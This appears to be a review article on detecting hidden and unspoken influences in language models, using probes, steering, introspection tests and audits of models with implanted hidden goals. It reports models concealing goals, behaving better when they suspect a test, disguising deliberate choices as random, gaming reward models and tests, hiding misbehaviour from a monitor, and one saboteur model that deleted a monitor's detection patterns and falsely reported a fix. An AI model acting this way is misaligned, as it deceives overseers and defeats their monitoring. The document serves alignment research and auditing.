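The researchers then trained four smaller models to report better. They took each model's own responses, kept the reasoning and answer, and replaced only the last line with the correct report according to the removal test. On new questions with user suggestions, scores rose considerably:

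| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62% | 85% |

A model could score between 76% and 89% on this test just by crediting the user whenever its answer matched the suggestion. The researchers therefore also scored the matching answers separately, where this rule gets 50%. Qwen3-8B still improved from 49% to 77% on those answers, so it had learned more than the rule.

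When the researchers taught Qwen3-8B to write in its reasoning that a suggestion was shaping its answer, the reasoning scored 74%, but the final line stayed at 50%. Training the final line instead increased how often it contradicted a report drafted in the reasoning, from 2% to 26% of responses with such a draft.

The trained models may predict whether a suggestion mattered by judging how likely they were to know the answer already, rather than by observing their own processing. Zhou and colleagues found that training worked better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, but they do not claim that the models introspect.

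The improvement also depended on what the training covered. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score for reporting the influence of tool outputs from 72% to 53%. Training it on four kinds of information raised its score by 24 percentage points for labels attached to the question, which the training had not included, but by only 1 point for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). All of this information pointed to a particular answer, so the training may not help a model report the influence of details that don't, such as an applicant's religion.

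Training that targets reasoning directly can also make unwanted strategies harder to detect. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models received rewards for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such reasoning while still carrying out the unwanted strategy.

Blandfort and colleagues had models make a choice, then asked them about influences on it. Their test about which group of people to save included cues in favour of each group, which revealed sensitivities that a baseline alone would miss. In 44% of the comparisons where models had seemed neutral, one cue moved them significantly more easily than the other. Some cues had the opposite effect to the one intended. Given a choice between five young people and six old people, DeepSeek normally saved the old, but when a cue favoured old people, it saved the young in six of eight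 runs.

The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their choice and whether it had succeeded. For cues that had significantly backfired, models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them in 78% of the sampled cases. This percentage does not show how many denials were false. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50 to 65 in every 100 trials, it may have changed only 15 of those 65 choices, and a denial could be true for the other 50. A denial may also mean only that the model did not comply with the cue. DeepSeek had few backfires, but it acknowledged the effect in 92% of them.

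### Whether a model can resist the influence

In some of these experiments, researchers also told the model to ignore the influence. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose between two leisure activities for a group of friends "completely at random", without using any preferences. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they liked each of the 100 activities. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it chose each activity, so its choices followed its preferences despite the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias when they used the most reasoning.

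GPT-5.5 could largely remove the bias when it was able to flip a virtual coin, which reduced the correlation to 0.14. With a clock that gave the time to the microsecond, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often saw the time before deciding how to turn it into a choice. Some cases look more like concealment than a failure of control, because a summary of a model's reasoning indicated that the model had deliberately chosen its favourite activity, while its answer presented the choice as random.

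The fairness instructions in the grading experiment mainly tested whether the agents avoided reading the labels. Telling the agents to load only the columns of the file that were appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. A stricter instruction to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both, but an agent that follows it never reads the labels. The results therefore do not show whether Codex could disregard a label it had already read, which makes them weaker evidence that the influence is automatic than they first appear.

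Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, put the information in the prompt, where the model could not avoid it. In 24 workplace decisions, models chose between a more cautious and a less cautious action, sometimes after reading an account of failures or successes elsewhere. Without an account, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious action 41% of the time. This fell to under 1% after accounts of failures and rose to 83% after accounts of successes. These shifts are not necessarily errors, because a manager might reasonably learn from such accounts.

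A shopping task removed this ambiguity by telling models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The prompt also contained reviews of features outside the list, such as packaging. On average, praise for the wrong product made five open models 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and criticism made them 17 points more likely. Drawing attention to the product apparently mattered far more than whether the review praised or criticised it. When they answered without written reasoning, the models could not fully apply an explicit rule that made the reviews irrelevant.

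In the workplace decisions, the researchers also tried reminding the models to evaluate the information critically. This reduced the average effect of negative accounts by about 37%, but did not reduce the effect of positive ones. Part of the reduction came from the models becoming more cautious in general, rather than better at ignoring the account. When the researchers tested the reminder without any account, it lowered the rate of less cautious choices from 43% to 34%, which left less room for a negative account to lower it further.

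Most of these runs had no written reasoning, so they cannot show that models left an influence out of it. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the workplace decisions with reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the effect of positive accounts grew by 24 percentage points. In the reasoning they examined, the model noted that an account was limited evidence but still used it to justify its recommendation. An influence can therefore change a model's decision even when the reasoning mentions it and gives a good argument for discounting it.

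## Reading and altering activations to find unspoken influences

The experiments described so far change a model's input and compare its outputs. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also read a concept from them, add or remove it, and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a concept with a probe

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe, or simple classifier, for the concept of being tested. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and the other that it was talking to a real user. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

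v = average of [a(evaluator prompt) − a(user prompt)]

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Here a(x) is the list of numbers that one layer produces for prompt x, and dividing by the length ‖v‖ leaves only a direction. (The researchers subtract in the opposite order, which just reverses the sign.) The score of a new prompt is how far its activation extends in that direction:

s(x) = a(x) · v̂

Suppose activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for evaluator prompts and (1, 1) for user prompts. Then v is (2, 0), v̂ is (1, 0), and a new prompt with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for both sets.

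The researchers then scored real conversations and questions from a benchmark on honesty. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test question scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real message. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best layer scored above 0.7 in each of six open models, and a random direction did not separate the prompts this way. But some layers scored below 0.5, so picking the best one slightly overstates how well the probe works. The probe may also have partly picked up differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and real messages.

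Other probes learn a weight for each number from labelled examples. Such a probe can succeed by learning quirks of its examples, so Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) trained and tested each probe in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* 20 times, with different splits of the data and different random starts. They also used control tasks with arbitrary labels. If a probe does equally well on these tasks, its accuracy reflects its own ability to learn and not what the model represents.

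Even a well-tested probe shows only that a concept can be read from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Waldis and colleagues tested models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. At the words of the sentence, the right answer was about equally readable however the prompt asked for it, and its readability was almost unrelated to the models' performance (a correlation of −.15). At the words of the model's answer, the correlation was .62. So if a probe found religion at the words describing a loan applicant's faith, that would be weak evidence that religion influenced the decision. Finding it where the model writes its verdict would be better evidence, though still only a correlation.

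### Adding and removing a direction

Steering tests whether a direction can affect behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds the vector to its activations:

a → a + α · m · v̂

Here m is the average length of the model's activations, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. If α is too large, the model breaks down. Qwen3-32B, for instance, returned empty responses at some strengths.

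Heidari and colleagues steered four models along a direction associated with being tested. A judge model rated how openly each response showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3, and steering raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. But without steering, the same direction, used as a probe, barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The highest correlation in any model or layer was .19, in Qwen3-32B. This is partly because only about 5% of that model's responses showed any sign of awareness, so even a probe that ranked all of them at the top would reach a correlation of only about .39. However, random directions reached .13 in the same model and did better than the probe in four of the six models.

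Adding a direction associated with tests to a model's activations can make the model talk about tests, even if its remarks about tests normally have another cause. Similarly, pushing a car can make it move, but this does not show how it normally moves.

To find out whether a model needs a direction, researchers remove it:

a → a − (a · v̂)v̂

This sets the score on that direction to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers can also switch off whole attention heads, as in the priming experiments. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used both methods on models completing phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The researchers picked the ten heads in each model that most affected these answers. On 400 scenarios from another dataset, switching off these heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference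 between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Switching off ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

The models also represented whether a phrase concerned morality, manners, taste or some other standard. Removing the direction for morality from one layer weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. This suggests that a model can represent a category clearly but hardly use it. The small effect does not prove this, because the same information may also exist in another direction or reappear in a later layer.

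Liga and colleagues also trained a separate network to find features, which are directions in a model's activations. The features that seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. A feature's label is therefore only a guess until someone tests it by varying the suspected causes of its response one at a time.

### Models that represent being tested

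The best-documented unspoken state in language models is recognising that they are being tested. Safety testers want to know how a model behaves in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B classified existing safety tests as tests. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open models almost never mention that they might be in a test when researchers place them in scenarios that could lead an agent to misbehave.

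Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed this recognition. They chose 14 directions that might represent or support it. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as undergoing testing and one describing it as talking to a user. The other ten were features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time, on several sets of prompts that gave it a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence before an audit.

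| Set of prompts | Model mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the first set, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model is not enough to make it misbehave. The control is a better match for the chosen features than for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the strengths of those vectors varied.

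These results are weaker evidence about unspoken recognition than they seem. On the first two sets, the model usually wrote that it was being tested, so suppression may have worked by removing that statement from its reasoning. On the financial crimes, where the model rarely mentioned a test, suppression did not change its actions. Anthropic raises the same ambiguity about a separate series of longer conversations, in which steering conditions with fewer mentions of a test tended to have more misbehaviour. An internal state could cause both, or writing "this is a test" could itself make the model less likely to misbehave.

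In a more relevant response, the model had to decide before a compliance scan whether to delete files that incriminated it. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the test directions, it deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of a test contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not reason about the deletion, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning or made it take every available action. The directions may also mix recognition of a test with ethical behaviour, though the prompt pairs do not mention right or wrong.

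Removing only the words is a better way to separate a model's recognition of a test from what it writes about it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model, so the influence did not need to be written down in these models. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, the result shows that such an influence is possible, but not how often it occurs.

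Training the behaviour in does help, because researchers then know what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* used type hints in the same way and found that a steering vector could make a model act during a test as it would in real use. Researchers don't know in advance how an ordinary model acts when it thinks it isn't being tested, so if it behaves worse under steering, that could be its true behaviour or damage caused by the steering.

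In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used controls that match the steering vectors more closely. The researchers suppressed three directions in an early version of the model, for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As with the steering vectors, they built the control vectors from pairs of sentences, but on neutral subjects such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. It had little effect on deception, for which no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two previous Claude models did without it.

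Other models respond differently. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering away from test awareness doubled how often Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks based on real data. But steering towards test awareness made models more likely to carry out hypothetical harmful tasks. Recognising a test therefore does not always make a model more cautious, since a test may also imply that nothing real is at stake. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

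### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can also use steering to test whether a model can report on its own state. They add a known concept to the model's activations and compare the model's report with that concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

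Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, at the layer and injection strength that worked best. To succeed, it had to say that it detected something before it had written the concept's name, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The requirement about order matters because steering towards "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", and it could then notice what it had written. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make the model say yes, and found that they did not on unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model might also claim a detection because this lets it talk about the word. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

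In some of the failures, the injected concept clearly influenced the model's text, but the model could not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the question did not explain injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

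In a related experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply, such as "bread", in the model's place. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations at the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, so a researcher could make the account false by changing them.

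Others have repeated the basic result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Vogel in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a task by Godet in which a model detected injections more often than chance without answering yes or no. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering. These models detected it up to 95.5% of the time and named 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms. An untrained model may therefore fail to report an injection partly because it has not been trained to do so.

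The main criticism is that a model could give a correct report without recognising that the concept was in its own activations. It could say yes because something is unusual, and name the right concept because the injected vector makes that word more likely. Lederman and Mahowald, who also replicated the effect, investigated whether steering makes the model assign ordinary text a low probability and therefore report that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change in their activations from a matching change in their input.

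*Latent Introspection* found signs of detection in the models' output probabilities, as well as the signal in the middle layers. An injection made the answer "yes" more likely, although the models normally still answered "no". The probabilities are therefore a more sensitive test of awareness than the written answers.

### Telling a model what not to think about

Lindsey also tested whether the model could control its internal states, which is a separate ability from detecting them. Lindsey told the model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at each word of the copied sentence aligned with the direction for "aquariums", using the directions for other words as a baseline.

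This is an opposition design that measures activations inside the model. Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", and reading a word tends to activate its concept. The instruction in the inclusion condition ("think about aquariums") adds to this effect, while the one in the exclusion condition ("don't think about aquariums") opposes it. The difference in activation between the two conditions shows how much control the instruction gives, and any activation above the baseline in the exclusion condition is the part of the effect that the instruction did not remove.

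Every model represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, it stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to do so. Positive and negative statements that mentioned the word ("I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums") produced a much smaller difference or none, so the model was not just reacting to the word "don't".

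The measurement is cleaner than the probes on forbidden concepts described earlier, because Lindsey took it while the model was writing an unrelated sentence, some distance from the forbidden word. The process-dissociation equations still do not apply, because they use response rates, and similarity to a direction is a matter of degree with no natural maximum.

It is also unclear whether the remaining activation counts as a failure, because a model may need to represent a word to follow an instruction about it. A prompt that mentions the word without any instruction would be a useful comparison, as in the white bear experiments. If the aquarium concept were weaker under "don't think about aquariums" than under that prompt, this would show some suppression, while a stronger concept would be evidence of rebound.

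Internal results can't replace behavioural ones, because a model can represent a concept without it affecting the text. Opus 4.1 and the Claude 3 models all represented something they had been told not to think about. In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above baseline in the final layer, where the model chooses its next word. In Opus 4.1, it had fallen back to baseline by that layer, so it had effectively no way left to change the text.

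### Putting activations into words

A probe can only find the concept it was built to find. Some newer tools instead describe activations in ordinary language. One kind, called an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model recognises that it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training makes the estimate as close as possible:

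Error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Share of variation captured = 1 − Error / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The trained tools captured 60 to 80% of the variation, so the descriptions leave out a substantial part.

This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, because some early attempts without this step produced garbled descriptions. They also checked for a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

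Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test, so tools for detecting this are hard to validate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model to write a meaningless marker whenever it recognises a test, which provides a label to compare with other measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to suspect a test and checked whether descriptions of its activations changed accordingly. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test.

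The model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in writing. In a comparison group of 50 coding sessions from real use, it counted as aware in two, both of which were about designing evaluations. Steering towards or away from a test moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11.

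These checks show that the measure responds to the right things, but its absolute values mean little. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test for one token in 1,000, about 5% of conversations would count as aware, because one mention among 50 tokens is enough. The measure can also be too low. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected that suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

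In the steering check, the researchers add a vector for "test" to the activations and find that the descriptions then mention tests. This shows that the tool can read the vector, but not that the model was in this state beforehand. The term "GPQA-style", after a well-known science test, also appeared in some descriptions of benchmark questions. This might reflect the model's own recognition, but the verbaliser is a copy of the same model and could have recognised the format itself from what the activation contained about the question. The researchers think a verbaliser is less able to add such inferences because it receives only a single activation, but they present this as speculation.

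For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the same kind of tool on simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, only seven turns showed such awareness. Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real conversations about high-stakes subjects. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the tool's descriptions, so at least one of the two methods often measures something else.

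### When the describing model invents content

The descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the tool wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as naming a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the text and found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The claims that matter for finding unspoken influences are about the model's own reasoning, and nobody can check those in this way because there is no text to compare them with.

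Activation oracles have a similar weakness, but it depends more on how the researcher words the question. Rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident explanation about how memorable a brand name was. An oracle can build a plausible answer from the question, as a witness can from a leading question. A description that mentions a test unprompted is better evidence that the model suspected one than a "yes" from an oracle asked directly.

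The safest use of these tools is to suggest explanations that researchers then test in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

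*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on a later model, raises the concern that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. The concern applies here too, because copies of Claude write the descriptions and another Claude model judges many of their claims.

### What suppression by a researcher shows about control

A small experiment on Opus 4.6 combines most of these methods. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward for even ones. The model always chose an odd number without this line, but almost always chose an even one when it was included, and never mentioned the reward. Up to this point, the experiment works like the ones that change a single detail of the input.

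The descriptions of the activations referred to the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model then chose odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. Unlike changing the input, this identifies a representation that can carry the influence. It also answers one objection to steering, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. The behaviour depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, so the same mechanism may not operate elsewhere.

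None of this shows whether the influence is automatic in the sense that it would persist if the model were told to ignore the reward, because the researchers changed the activations and gave no such instruction. Steering might have the same effect on a model that could easily have ignored the reward and on one that could not. Behavioural experiments test directly whether a model can ignore an influence when told to. They need only the model's answers, so researchers can use them on models whose activations are not available. But when an instruction fails, the answers alone do not show why.

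The two approaches would be more informative together. In the loan experiment, a researcher with access to the model's activations could build a direction representing the applicant's religion and remove it. If this eliminated the 3.7-point difference in approvals, and removing a comparable neutral direction did not, the influence would depend on that representation. The researcher could then restore the direction and tell the model to ignore religion. If approvals became equal while religion remained readable from the activations, the model would have kept religion from affecting its decisions while still representing it. If the difference persisted until the researcher removed the direction again, the influence would be automatic by the control criterion, and the researcher would know which representation it depended on.

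## Audits of models with implanted hidden behaviours

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had no independent record of what was influencing the model. A hidden-objective audit avoids this problem by having one group of researchers train a behaviour or goal into a model that does not disclose it. An investigator who has not been told what was trained in tries to discover it, and the first group can then check the investigator's conclusion against what they trained.

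### Anthropic's 2025 audit

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training. The model learned to exploit the reward models' systematic mistakes and to keep the goal secret. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

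Four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and no team can take the same test twice. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers repeated the audit with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading activations. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs and tended to stick to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

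Success depended mainly on reading activations and searching the training data, neither of which requires the model to describe its goal. In one example, the activations suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by talking to the model. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same audit it used as the test.

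The goal is fairly realistic. OpenAI notes that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what their grader wants without special prompting.

### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because testing a method on one model with one goal can't show whether it works in general. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it. The other half learned from documents that described it as a quirk of a fictional model called PRISM-4, and were later told that they were PRISM-4. The researchers then used one of two methods to train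 each model not to admit to its behaviour when questioned.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the implanted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them matched. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

The most successful tools prompt the model in unusual ways. In text completion, it continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In prefilling, it continues a reply whose first words someone else has chosen. For each tool, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

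| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and records of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

When the investigator had to write the prompts for the top three tools itself, they were no better than chat alone (34.5 to 35.0%).

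User sampling, in which a model writes a user's message, works like an indirect test in psychology. The models that favoured Anthropic's researchers rarely revealed this in chat, but the users they invented said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies. With user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

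The percentages are better for comparing tools than for judging how well audits work in general. With ten guesses, an investigator might be right by luck, having listed a common fault such as flattery without any evidence. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in an ordinary model.

### Why the training method matters

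Success rates depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

Varied text completions succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups were the same size, so the average for the two demonstration-trained groups, x, follows:

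(86.6 + 82.6 + 2x) / 4 = 58.0, so x = 31.4

The tool suits document-trained models because they learned about their behaviour from plain text describing it and can reproduce similar text when continuing a passage. Demonstration-trained models saw only examples of the behaviour, so they have no description to repeat.

Tools that read or alter activations showed a similar pattern. In the easiest group, their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In both groups with the stronger training against confession, their average was more than three percentage points below that of chat alone. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

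The ranking of the tools therefore partly reflects how well each matches the way the researchers built the models. Nobody knows which kind of training most resembles the way an ordinary model picks up an unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of its activations. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find.

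### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. In the simplest case, it never used the tool at all, as happened in two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read the records of automated safety tests questioned the model roughly a third as often as those that could only chat with it. Half of the investigators with these records used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

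The third difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from a clue. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One tool listed the concepts active inside such a model, including the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

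The same tool was more helpful with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The tool's list mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator's success rate rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. With an activation oracle, the rate rose to 14 in 16. An audit can therefore fail because the investigator had no evidence or because the investigator did not know how to use the evidence available. Researchers need to test the tool and the investigator separately to tell which.

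### A better way to steer towards honesty

A later method of honesty steering did much better than the earlier one, whose poor result had appeared to count against the whole approach. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a specific mistake and then either admitted it or avoided the question.

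Earlier steering methods push every token by the same amount. The new method first calculates each token's score on the honesty direction, ρ = h · v̂, and changes only tokens that score below a threshold m. One version moves them all to a target value s:

h → h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

If the threshold is 2 and the target is 5, a token at 1 moves to 5, while a token at 3 stays at 3. A second version pushes each token in proportion to how far below the threshold it is.

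Investigators using the new steering tool found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91% of runs on the two document-trained groups from AuditBench. Herbster and colleagues report 35 to 39% for the earlier honesty-steering tool and 42 to 44% for no steering. AuditBench reports a lower figure for the earlier tool, about 29% on one of the two groups, but this difference is small compared with the improvement from the new tool. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some models and repeated every experiment after finding an error in their training data.

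AuditBench's conclusion that honesty steering harms an investigation therefore applies to one tool. Its broader conclusion, that the best prompting tools beat tools that use activations, is also weaker now. But the best prompting tool on the same two groups, varied text completions, had already reached 83 to 87%, so the new method roughly equals it there. Herbster and colleagues did not test the new method on the demonstration-trained models, where a better tool would be most useful.

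It is also unclear which changes made the difference. The new method used different examples, steered a different layer and left some tokens unsteered. Herbster and colleagues credit both the examples and the selective steering. The method should also be tested on models with no implanted behaviour, because the earlier tool produced false confessions.

### Teaching models to describe their own behaviour

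Another approach is to train a model to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own behaviour. The adapter also worked on models it had not been trained with. It produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of AuditBench's 56 models. An investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool in the comparison.

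Two of the models had never revealed their behaviour in response to direct questions or attempts to trick them, but with the adapter they described it in 22% and 26% of responses. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) added blends of two models to this kind of training, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on a copy of the model from the 2025 audit. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions described 16 of its 52 known habits, compared with two without it. No answer stated the goal that connected the habits. The model may have had no usable information about that goal, or the adapter may have failed to bring it out because it had been trained to report only one behaviour per model.

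The adapter often causes models to report a behaviour used in its training when they have none of those behaviours. In a test on two models that deliberately hid their abilities, 33.0% of responses mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% of responses from models that did not hide theirs. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would need to compare the rate of reports with that of similar models.

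### Audits closer to real use

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the sabotaging models deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

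An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who had two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always noted the sabotage when summarising individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors, so this test was easier than AuditBench in that respect.

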